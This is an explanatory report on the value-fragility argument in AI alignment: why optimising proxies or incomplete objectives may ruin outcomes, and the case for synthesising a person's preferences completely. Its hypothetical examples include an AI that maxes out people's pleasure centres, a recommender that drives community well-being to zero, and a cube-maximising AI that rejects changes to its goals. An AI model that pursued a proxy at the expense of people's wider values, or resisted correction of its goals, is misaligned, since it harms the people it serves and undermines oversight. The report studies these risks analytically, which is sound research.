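# Fragile human values and the case for synthesising preferences completely

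## The argument from fragile values to complete synthesis

An AI system that makes plans needs an objective, a standard for ranking the outcomes it could bring about. Its designer can write a short one, such as "maximise happiness", or try to assemble one from everything a person cares about, including wishes that conflict. The short objective is easier to state and check, but a powerful system might do harm in pursuing it. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) summarises the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper contains the often-repeated warning that an AI with the final goal "make people happy" would simply turn the pleasure centres of people's brains up to maximum.

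Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, call the worry behind this example *value fragility*. It is the claim that strongly optimising for a slightly wrong version of human values yields an outcome that is very bad by those values. One response, which Stuart Armstrong developed as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, is to stop searching for a good short objective and build a *complete synthesis*, a single objective based on all of a person's preferences, including contradictory ones. The alternative is a *simplified value model*, an objective that stands in for human values but has fewer components or a simpler form. "Maximise happiness" is an extreme example of a simplified value model.

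### Preferences, proxies and optimisation

A preference is a judgement that one situation is better than another, for example that going to the cinema with a friend is better than going alone. Armstrong uses this example in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, to show how little of the world a typical preference covers. This one involves only the film, the person, and whether the friend comes along, and it would stand even if almost everything else in the universe were different. He therefore calls it a *partial preference* and warns that nobody can infer from it what the person would want in every circumstance.

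People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them. An earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (Armstrong, 2018), uses the example of a person who likes eating bacon and wants to keep slim. These two ordinary preferences conflict. If the same person thinks that short-term cravings ought to count for less, that is a meta-preference.

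A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For the bacon eater, a crude one might score a year of breakfasts as

U = (w₁ × enjoyment of bacon) + (w₂ × slimness),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ fix how much of one good is worth giving up for some of the other. The size of the numbers means nothing in itself. Multiply every score by ten and the ranking of breakfasts stays the same. What matters is which goods appear in the formula and how they trade off.

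When what people care about is hard to measure, they often measure something easier instead. For example, people count their steps because they care about health, and schools compare test scores because they care about education. Both examples come from *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of when such substitutions do harm. In AI alignment, a *proxy* is an objective that an AI optimises in place of the true values.

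Optimisation means steering towards outcomes that score well on an objective. Someone who reads every review in the city before choosing a restaurant optimises harder than someone who picks the better of two nearby cafés. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalises this using a starting probability for each state the world might end up in and a number k for the optimiser's power. At k = 0 the probabilities don't change. As k grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit practically all the probability is on states whose scores are arbitrarily close to the best attainable. In one example, each state's starting probability is multiplied by e raised to the power k times its score, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. With four states and k = 1, the two better states become likelier than they were at the start, while at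 k = 10 only the best one does. A "strongly optimised" outcome is one produced when k is large.

Proxies also tend to fail at the far end. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it strongly. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its publication count as a proxy for good research. At first the research improves. But time is limited, and the count ignores originality and significance, so the staff start sending journals variations of the same paper. Publications keep rising while the research gets worse. John and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, find the same pattern in settings as different as central government and biological evolution: wherever a goal is pursued through an imperfect proxy in a complex system, there is pressure for the proxy to diverge from the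 goal.

### Five steps

The fragility claim goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), and Cross and colleagues credit him with this use of the word "fragile". He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. In support, he described minds that lack just one human value, such as the dislike of repetition. Four years later MIRI concluded that programmers should not give an AI an assortment of nice-sounding aims, but should have it work out what to do by modelling humans and how they decide. That left open what the AI should compute from such a model. Armstrong's 2018 post sketched an answer for a single person, and in June 2019 he expanded it into a research agenda, in which an AI gathers partial preferences from a person's mental models and combines them by weight.

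Neither Yudkowsky's essay nor Armstrong's 2018 post numbers its premises. Put in order, the reasoning that leads from one to the other runs like this:

1. Human values have many components.
2. Losing some single components ruins a strongly optimised outcome.
3. Designers cannot tell in advance which components those are.
4. Simplifying an objective discards components.
5. So the objective should keep as many of a person's preferences as it can, even at the price of elegance.

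These are claims of quite different kinds, and different sorts of evidence bear on them.

Whether human values have many components is an empirical question about people. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Its length settles little, because several entries might be one value under different names. This step of the argument requires components that do not reduce to one another, and the entry gives an evolutionary reason to expect them. Natural selection left humans with separate drives that keep operating whether or not they still serve reproduction, so there is no particular reason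 why they should reduce to one.

The claim about ruin combines a claim about what people value with a mathematical one about what an optimiser does to anything its objective leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) compare the designer to King Midas, who starved because his wish for a golden touch made no exception for food. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's objective depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly to increase one that does count, so the state would not be final.

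No theorem shows how bad it is for a given attribute to fall to its minimum. That depends on the attribute and on how low the minimum is. Yudkowsky writes that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. The premise is therefore about *some* components of value, and their number is unspecified. Whether any real AI system will optimise hard enough for the limit to matter is a separate empirical question.

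Because the premise covers only "some" components of value, the argument also needs the claim that designers have no reliable list of the components whose loss would be ruinous. With such a list, they could write a compact objective from those components alone and accept the loss of the rest. That they lack one is an empirical claim about their current knowledge, which research could change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base their model on the related assumption that engineering and cognitive limits make it intractable to list for a robot every attribute a person cares about. They also point to the "negative side effect", a familiar kind of error in AI safety that arises when a designer leaves out a feature that seemed irrelevant but turns out to matter.

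The claim that "simplifying discards components" is nearly true by definition. If a person's values have twenty components, none reducible to the others, then an objective with terms for only five of them omits the other fifteen. The claim depends on the first premise, though, because if all twenty were really forms of happiness, an objective with one term would lose nothing. It also covers only one way of simplifying, since a designer can keep every component and simplify the formula that combines them.

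The conclusion is a judgement about risk, because the four premises don't settle how much added length and disorder a designer should accept to lower the chance of losing something vital. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says he thinks the danger of dropping preferences that matter is much greater than whatever a designer might gain by making the result simpler or more elegant. He had already made the same comparison in 2018, when he wrote that giving more weight to philosophical consistency makes a synthesis more elegant and coherent, but also raises the risk that it goes disastrously wrong by losing key parts of human values.

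His complaint in that post was that people had been trying to resolve human values "too well and too elegantly". He said some produce systems that cover every case by ignoring most of what people value, such as hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering count. Others thoroughly analyse a tiny corner of the problem, as in the many papers on whether to divert a runaway trolley. He proposed a lower standard. A synthesis is *adequate* if it leads to no disaster by the person's current values, and if every strong value or meta-value strongly influences the result unless the person's other values point firmly the other way. Both of the bacon eater's wishes would survive such a synthesis to some degree. Armstrong considers only the values of a single person, and calls settling conflicts between different people the easier case.

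### Complexity is not fragility

Complexity and fragility are separate properties of values, though writers on the subject often mention them together. Values are *complex* if they need a long description, and *fragile* if errors in that description do significant harm.

MIRI lists the two as separate theses. The complexity thesis holds that even an idealised version of human preferences has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that produces it would be long. In another wiki entry also titled *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine an AI that can learn nothing more from people once its makers finish it. To act acceptably, such an AI would need a utility function containing a large amount of data.

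According to MIRI's fragility thesis, a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's telephone number does not reach someone who is 90% similar to him. On this view, successive ten-per-cent improvements to a goal system bring little value until it passes a threshold.

Fragility and complexity are separate properties. A telephone number is fragile but very simple, with only ten digits. A digital photograph is complex but not fragile, because it takes millions of numbers to record and a viewer would not notice if one of them were wrong. Human values could in principle resemble either. If they were like the photograph, a compressed version would be enough, however long the original. If they were like the telephone number, designers could write them out in full and check every detail. The case for complete synthesis depends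 on values being both long to describe and intolerant of at least some errors.

### Two ways to be slightly wrong

The definition of value fragility above refers to "a slightly wrong version" of human values, and a version can be wrong in at least two ways. *Omission fragility* is the claim that leaving out one component of value is enough to ruin the outcome. *Weighting fragility* is the claim that trading the components off wrongly is enough to ruin it, even if none is left out.

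Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant, an example that can illustrate both errors. The agent has a budget for ingredients, and better ingredients mean fewer meals. Suppose the owners' values are 2s + m, where s is customer satisfaction and m is the number of meals served. An agent whose objective is just m is missing a component, while one whose objective is s + 2m has both components but the wrong weights. The second agent will still raise satisfaction when it can do so without serving fewer meals, as the owners would want. Its choices differ from theirs only when more of one means less of the other, and then it will give up too much satisfaction to serve more meals.

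Neth calls an objective of the first sort a "subset proxy", and Cross and colleagues call the second sort a "tradeoff proxy". Even a careful designer may produce a tradeoff proxy. Neth considers a designer who knows that two features matter but has no idea how much, and so adds them up with equal weight. The resulting value model includes every component but is still simplified.

The founding texts include both omitted values and wrongly weighted ones, but don't distinguish between them. In Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, the mind that replays one experience forever has lost boredom altogether. In MIRI's 2013 retelling, an alien species has boredom, but set much lower than in humans. A designer would guard against these two errors differently. Keeping every preference a person has prevents omissions but does not determine the weights, which in Armstrong's scheme the AI must estimate from how strongly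 the person holds each value.

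## How losing one value can ruin an outcome

Yudkowsky's argument for omission fragility rests on three imagined minds. Each has nearly all human values in its objective but lacks one thing, and each turns the future into something he expects his readers to find worthless. Critics have answered that some of the missing values would re-emerge on their own because they are useful. The three cases also leave open how the remaining values combine with the missing one.

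### Three minds with one thing missing

*Value is Fragile* describes the best-known of the three, a mind without boredom that replays one experience forever. The experience could be intensely joyful and loving, and a person might be very glad to have it once.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) points out that people don't want to tire of breathing or thinking, but they do tire of playing one level of Super Mario Brothers, even if the colour of the pixels changes slightly each time. His rough rule is that people want novelty in the middle range, between the low-level processes that support everything else and high-level habits such as learning from evidence. In that range, an activity is new if people can still learn something from it. A designer who wrote only "never repeat an experience exactly" would get a mind that keeps playing the same level with slightly different pixels. An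 objective can therefore include a term called "boredom" and still leave out the human value.

Another of the minds knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something. It has the feeling of making an important discovery, finding the perfect lover or helping a friend, without doing any of them. Yudkowsky says it has become its own "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for an imagined device that supplies any experience on request. Yudkowsky thinks the future would have been good if the mind had pursued the feelings together with the things they refer to.

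Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that values everything humans value except conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but there would be no conscious being to enjoy them. He doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent.

Yudkowsky, who proposed the idea, thinks only some omissions are fatal, but he has no settled list of which ones. He calls it "a fool's errand" to list the most important human qualities, then names three (sympathy, boredom and consciousness) and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. The link between feelings and their objects isn't one of the three he names, and sympathy isn't among this section's three cases.

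The cases depend on readers' reactions, which differ. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* objected that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another mentioned players who have enjoyed thousands of games of Mario Kart. A third replied that such lives probably vary more than they seem to from outside, and that real video-game repetition would be unbearable. That seems right for most people, since even a devoted Mario Kart player eats, sleeps and sees friends between races. But one commenter saw no reason not to collapse into "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce pure pleasure, once everyone's duties to prevent suffering were done, so losing boredom would not ruin the outcome for that person. Armstrong's synthesis is built for one individual at a time, so it matters that the omissions that ruin an outcome may differ between individuals.

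The boredom example also works only if one moment, replayed endlessly, could satisfy all the other human values. A mind that kept the human love of real discovery could hardly be satisfied this way, because nobody discovers the same thing twice. If human values overlap, as boredom and the love of discovery seem to, the values a designer remembers will protect part of what the forgotten one was for.

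### Would boredom come back by itself?

One objection is that a capable AI would develop boredom even if its designers left it out. An agent that keeps doing the same thing misses better methods and may be destroyed by something it never learned about, so any AI capable enough to do science or build spaceships would explore. If every vital value arose this way, omissions would be harmless, because a capable AI would develop whatever values its designers forgot.

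Yudkowsky agrees that a capable agent would explore, but he denies that this amounts to boredom. His reply uses the *exploration–exploitation trade-off*, the problem of dividing limited time between looking for better options and using the best one found so far. In the textbook version, each lever in a row gives a different reward, and there is too little time to try them all. The best strategy is to try some levers, estimate how much the rewards vary, and then pull the best one found until time runs out.

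Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the newest version of the reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can only find the tastiest kind by trial. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one over a million years, trying every plausible kind once. When further improvements became infinitesimal, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that kind forever. This is a great deal of exploration by human standards, but it uses only a billionth of the agent's resources.

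People differ from this agent because of their evolutionary history. Exploring helped human ancestors reproduce, so natural selection built the tendency in as a feeling. Humans now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. An agent that explores only because exploring serves its other goals will stop when it no longer does. Two commenters briefly debated this on LessWrong, under an announcement of Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. One argued that efficient optimisers do "exhibit boredom" while most of a search space is unexplored. The other asked whether that wasn't like saying that optimisers experience hunger whenever they need to eat.

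An agent that notices it lacks a value may still have no reason to add it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can predict that a version of itself that also wanted happiness would be glad of the change. But it can also predict that this version would make fewer cubes, and it judges the plan by the number of cubes, so it would reject the change. They compare the AI to a person offered a pill that would create an obsession with titanium cubes. The person would later beg to keep the obsession, but that is no reason to take the pill.

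The reply defeats the claim that usefulness guarantees boredom, but it is weaker as a prediction about which minds will exist. It assumes that searching brings diminishing returns, and an agent whose goal kept raising hard new problems would go on exploring, though only problems relevant to its goal. Yudkowsky also wrote that "the vast majority" of possible optimisers would settle down to repetition. A reader in the discussion that LessWrong files under *What is human morals and metamorals?* objected that this depends on how one counts, and suggested that mutation may more easily produce something that always explores than something that explores for a while and then stops. The objection is fair, since nobody picks an AI at random from the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, but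 insist that the result is very unlikely to match the human version. Andreas Elpidorou, a philosopher who studies boredom, similarly argues in *Scientific American* that it would be foolish to claim that future machines will necessarily be bored, and equally foolish to ignore the possibility.

### Whether competition would produce values like ours

Another objection is that selection will produce a future dominated by creatures with something like human tastes. If boredom evolved because it helped, minds with it will outcompete minds without it. A commenter in the same discussion accepted that relentlessly optimising a badly chosen objective would make the universe dull, but argued that this would happen only if a single agent had a lasting and overwhelming advantage over everything else. Otherwise, many entities would compete and no single objective would shape everything.

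Yudkowsky conceded part of this. In that discussion he rated the chance that an evolved alien species would have a human style of boredom as "medium", analogues of pleasure and pain as "high", and a sense of humour as "low". For a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, he rated pleasure and pain "medium" and boredom and humour "low". So he thinks natural selection might well produce some of what humans value, and he is mostly pessimistic about minds that come from a different process. The economist Robin Hanson, who had read all the essays leading up to Yudkowsky's conclusion but still disagreed with it, asked him whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that people judge evolution's path to be fortunate by using the values it gave them.

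Selection also need not stop at the values people have now. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* explores scenarios in which unguided evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that humans care about. He argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help future intelligent life to survive. Competition might preserve exploration, since that helps an agent to compete, but the objection gives no comparable reason to expect humour, or enjoyment that serves no purpose. A designer who left these out would have little reason to trust competition to restore them.

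### Sums, products and minimums

If a value is missing and nothing restores it, how much is lost depends on whether the other values can make up for it. The formula that combines the values determines whether they can.

An example invented for this report shows the difference. Ten equally important components of value share 100 units of a resource, and each component's level is the number of units it receives. An even split gives each component 10 units. If an optimiser ignores one component and divides everything evenly among the other nine, those nine get about 11.11 units each and the ignored one gets none.

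If total value is the sum of the levels, it is still 100 after the optimiser has destroyed one of the ten things that mattered, because each unit adds the same amount to the total wherever it goes.

Suppose instead that each component has diminishing returns, so that total value is the sum of the square roots of the levels. The even split scores 10 × √10, or about 31.6. With one component at zero, the score is 9 × √11.11, or 30, a loss of about 5%.

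Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten levels together and takes the tenth root, the even split scores 10. With one component at zero, the product and the score are both zero, even though the other nine components have all gone up.

Under a geometric mean, giving a component too little weight does less damage than omitting it. Suppose the optimiser includes all ten components but gives one a weight of one twentieth instead of the correct one tenth, and divides the remaining weight equally among the other nine. It then allocates 5 units to the underweighted component and about 10.56 to each of the others. With the correct weights, this allocation scores about 9.8, a loss of 2%. The table also includes the minimum, a rule that sets total value equal to the level of the lowest component.

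| Rule for combining | Even split | One component gets nothing | One component gets 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 31.6 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Minimum | 10 | 0 | 5 |

On these numbers, a person whose values combine like a geometric mean should worry far more about omitted values than about wrong weights. Both errors are serious if the values combine like a minimum. Armstrong's scheme includes a softened version of the minimum.

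These rules belong to one family. People who build indices of national wellbeing face the same choice between them, and *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a critical review of how they do it, sets the family out as the *generalised mean*. For n components with levels x₁ to xₙ it is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes the same way a sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The *elasticity of substitution*, economists' measure of how easily one good can replace another, equals 1/(1 − p) here. It is infinite for the average, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. The sum of square roots ranks outcomes as the formula does at p = ½, where the elasticity is 2.

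In the ten-component example, ignoring one component leaves a fraction 0.9^((1−p)/p) of the best score for any p between 0 and 1. About a third of the value is lost at p = 0.2, and about 61% at p = 0.1. A single omission loses all the value only when p is zero or below, so omission fragility in its strict form holds only if human values have a p in that range. A p slightly above zero would still make them fragile enough for most purposes.

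The example is limited in three ways. First, it assumes that the ignored component gets exactly nothing. A component reduces the geometric mean to zero only if it is itself zero, as the wellbeing review points out, and a component that nobody optimises for may still get something as a by-product. If it got a tenth of a unit, the geometric mean would be 6.9, a loss of 31%. Second, the 2% figure doesn't cover severe errors of weight, whose effects can approach those of an omission. An optimiser that gave the component a weight of one thousandth would produce the same division as the one in which it got a tenth of a unit by accident. Third, the 2% figure doesn't apply to every set of feasible outcomes. Cross and colleagues found conditions in which wrong trade-offs lead to catastrophe even though no attribute is missing.

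The example also assumes that no component can fall below zero. If the omitted component is freedom from suffering, an optimiser that ignores it might push its level far below zero. If that level falls to −100 while the other nine components add up to 100, the total is 0. Values that simply add up can therefore also be fragile if the objective leaves out a harm that can grow without limit.

The percentage of value lost also depends on the scale used to measure it. The geometric mean of the ten levels, which is the tenth root of their product, ranks outcomes in the same order as the product itself. But the halved weight lowers the geometric mean by 2% and the product by 19%. Neither figure is the true loss until the scale is fixed, which can be done by considering which gambles are worth taking. Correcting the weight would be worth up to a 19% risk of ending up with nothing if the product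 is the right scale, but only up to a 2% risk if the geometric mean is.

### Value as a product of many factors

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make the most developed case for a product in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay about how hard it is to reach a future close to the best possible. They use gambles of this kind to set the scale. An excellent future is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the excellent one and near-term extinction is better than getting the other for certain. Extinction scores 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve scores 1. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5.

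Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, in a world without war or environmental destruction. They then list ways in which it could still have lost most of the value within reach. Some closely resemble Yudkowsky's cases. The future might consist of nearly identical lives, each fine-tuned for wellbeing, which could lose almost all the achievable value if variety matters. It might be full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. That future could lack almost everything of value on an objective list theory, which holds that things like knowledge and friendship are good for people apart from how they feel. Hedonists, who think that only experience counts, would instead consider it wasteful to spend resources on a world of striving and achievement when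 happiness machines could have used them. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that there is often "no safe option" that most reasonable moral views would accept.

They suggest that one flaw could undo so much because the value of the future may be a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, each of N factors takes a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected product is 1/2ᴺ, which shrinks quickly as N grows. With five factors, it is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile then scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible, scores about 0.48. So a future better than three quarters of the alternatives gets only about 7% of what was achievable, and fewer than 2% of futures get even half.

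The model's result depends heavily on drawing the factors at random. Random draws describe a world in which nobody steers towards high scores on the factors, so they are a better model of a component that an optimiser ignores than of one it pursues with slightly wrong weights. The model also assumes that value is the product of the factors. It shows what would follow from that assumption, but the reasons for accepting it have to come from elsewhere.

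### Which moral views are easy to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if it ranks a wide range of futures close to the best, and *fussy* if only a narrow range will do. More exactly, a view is fussy if mostly great futures are very unlikely, say below 1%, assuming humanity survives and nobody tries any harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes.

On some views, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources devoted to good things. A future must then meet two conditions to come close to the best possible. First, it must use nearly all the resources within reach. About 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Second, it must put those resources to nearly the best use, because the best uses are probably far better than typical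 ones. Part of the evidence for this is a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

A view can instead set a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its value is still roughly proportional to resources, and the view is as fussy as it would be without a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough for humanity to get near it, how fussy the view is depends on how it combines good and bad things.

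Suppose the choice is between a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and a future with 5 units of good and no bad. On one kind of view, we subtract the bad from the good, so the first future is better, by 9 to 5. On another kind, we apply the ceiling to the goods and a separate curve to the bads, then add the results. Extra good then counts for little beyond a certain point, while each bit of bad still counts, so the second future may be better. If a civilisation is spread over 10²² stars and one part in 10²² of it is bad, it contains a whole star system's worth of bad things. On the second kind of view, and on Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, that is enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

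The only easygoing views are those that subtract bad from good before applying a low limit to the value humanity itself can add. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible for other reasons. One is that when vast amounts of good and bad nearly cancel, adding a single pleasant solar system can lift the future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

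A future that isn't mostly great may still be wonderful, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say, so it doesn't follow that most plausible views are fragile in the sense that matters for Armstrong's argument. In one of their examples, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two utilitarian views that have a ceiling and 0.0001 on one that has none. Even on that last view it is better than extinction, and the people in it are equally happy whichever view is used to score it. Value fragility means that the outcome is *very bad* by the person's values, which is a much worse failing than falling short of a cosmic maximum. The two are equivalent only for someone who regards a missed opportunity on that scale as a disaster.

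Views concerned mainly with preventing suffering are a special case. If suffering were all that mattered, a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock would be close to perfect. All three of Yudkowsky's ruined futures could also be acceptable, since one has no conscious beings and the other two might contain only pleasure. A great many wrong objectives would produce acceptable outcomes by this standard, because most things that could fill a universe don't suffer.

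The same view has to count human extinction as an excellent result, so few people would accept it as a summary of what they care about. The view is also easy to satisfy only if the AI's wrong objective doesn't lead it to create minds. An AI that filled the galaxies with thinking workers, or with people whose lives were slightly wrong, could do enormous harm by this view's standards. An AI seems more likely to create such minds if its objective is close to human values than if it is about paperclips.

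### Do human values multiply?

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two observations from ordinary life in favour of treating an outcome's value as a product of factors. One is that individual wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if it were the product of many factors. But this shows how the causes of wealth combine, and people don't usually want wealth for itself.

Their other observation concerns wellbeing. Someone who has good health, close relationships and material comfort, but also severe depression or chronic pain, is one problem away from the best life available today. Yet their overall wellbeing might be much closer to that of a typical person than to that of the very fortunate. Many people will recognise this, and it counts against a plain sum of equally weighted factors, which would take off only one factor's share. But a typical life is still far better than nothing, so the example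 supports limited substitution between the components of a good life, without showing that losing one component removes all the value. A sum with unequal weights would also explain the example if freedom from severe pain had a very large weight.

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines health, education and income, and until 2009 it took their arithmetic mean. *Reconstructing the Human Development Index at the Individual Level from Survey Microdata* (2026) explains that the programme then switched to a geometric mean so that excellence in one of the three could not fully offset a severe deficit in another. The programme based this switch on a judgement about what an index ought to reward, rather than on measurements of how people trade health against education, so the formula doesn't show how people make that trade-off. The OECD's Better Life Index still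 uses an arithmetic mean.

The change also made less difference than one might expect. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a statistical study of several such indices, recalculated the 2010 index with a linear formula and found that the relative importance of the three dimensions stayed the same. It attributes this to their similar variances and covariances.

It would also be very hard to tell from people's everyday choices which of the three rules they follow. In the ten-component example, moving one unit between components from an even split leaves the plain sum unchanged, lowers the sum of square roots by about 0.03% and lowers the geometric mean by 0.1%. The rules differ sharply only when some component is close to zero, and few people ever choose between whole futures like that. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about theories of wellbeing. The rival theories mostly agree today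 on how to help people, but they could diverge sharply for a civilisation able to design new kinds of beings.

Philosophers haven't settled how values are structured either. Daniel Muñoz has compiled twelve open questions about modelling values as vectors (lists of scores on separate dimensions), starting with how many dimensions there are.

The evidence for a strict product is therefore thin. It comes from intuitions about imagined futures, a suggestive example about pain and depression, and the choices of people who design indices. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that the components of a good life replace one another imperfectly, but under that claim an omission could remove anything from a few per cent of the value to nearly all of it. More direct evidence would have to come from asking people about extreme cases, such as what risk of extinction they would accept to restore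 friendship to a future that has everything else they care about. Someone who would accept at most a 5% risk has values like the sum of square roots, while someone who would accept almost any risk has values like the product, at least for friendship. The same person might answer quite differently about humour.

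## What has been proved about objectives that omit or misweigh values

Nobody has measured how a person's values combine, but researchers can make assumptions about the values, the world and the optimiser, and prove what follows. The results published since 2020 support some versions of the fragility claim and refute others, depending mostly on what it means for an objective to be "slightly wrong".

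### A recommender that counts two things out of four

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person's utility U rises with each of L attributes, but the robot's objective rises with only J of them, where J < L. The resource constraint is C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C increases with every attribute, so the attributes cannot all keep increasing indefinitely. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

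The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four quantities. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality.

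Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and about 6.8 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 17.6. The total rises at first as the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, because squaring means that the seventh unit of well-being takes far more resources than the third unit of revenue. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5, but the system continues because its own score is still rising. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, utility also rose, levelled off and fell, and it ended below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

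Both missing attributes end at their floors, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem requires. The proof works because lowering a missing attribute frees resources for one that the objective includes. This isn't always true in practice. If users leave when a community turns unpleasant, then their well-being brings in revenue, and a system that maximises revenue will preserve some well-being. The model excludes such cases by assuming that C increases with every attribute.

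Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since the missing attributes might not have been worth the resources they required. In the recommender example, optimising an objective that ignores half of what the designers care about still achieves 71% of the best attainable total.

### When an omission becomes arbitrarily costly

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first, which concerns trade-offs, is that for any level of utility u, the set of states that C allows and that the person rates at u or better is *compact*. In this model, that means moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that C rules out or that the person rates below u. The second is that the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough for the chosen u. When both hold, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes utility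 below u, however low u is.

The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the robot's objective among all states the person rates at u or better. Such a state exists by compactness. Because the floor is low, an omitted attribute can be lowered a little and the freed resources spent on an attribute the objective includes, which raises the robot's score. The new state then scores higher than every state rated u or better, so the person must rate it below u. The robot's optimum scores at least as high as this new state, so the person rates it below u too.

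An example from Neth shows how large the damage can be. Happiness is x, beauty is y, true utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The optimiser maximises happiness alone. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the optimiser stops at 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a true utility of 4.25. If the floor is −100 instead, it lowers beauty to −100 to gain less than 0.08 of a unit of happiness, and true utility falls to about −95.7. A person would refuse this trade almost immediately, but the optimiser makes it because its objective has no term for beauty.

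Neth also gives a case in which the trade-off condition fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the optimiser maximises y alone. Each unit of x it gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If the floor under x drops to −100, y rises to 105 and true utility to 110, so the omission does no harm. But if the optimiser maximises only x and y can fall to −100, true utility falls to −95. When the trade-off condition fails, the theorem guarantees only that some incomplete objective avoids unlimited damage, and others may still cause it.

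Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the trade-off condition holds if the utility an attribute adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Such diminishing returns are plausible for most of the things people want. The low-floor condition is much harder to meet. Nobody can have fewer than zero friends, so optimising an objective that leaves out friendship can't reduce friendship indefinitely. Pain and fear are better candidates, because there can always be more minds to suffer them.

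### Worse than today

Neth objects that the theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because floors may not be low. In the happiness and beauty example, suppose the world starts with 2 units of each, a total of 4. Maximising happiness with a floor of zero raises the total to 4.25, so the optimiser leaves the world slightly better off even though the trade-off condition holds.

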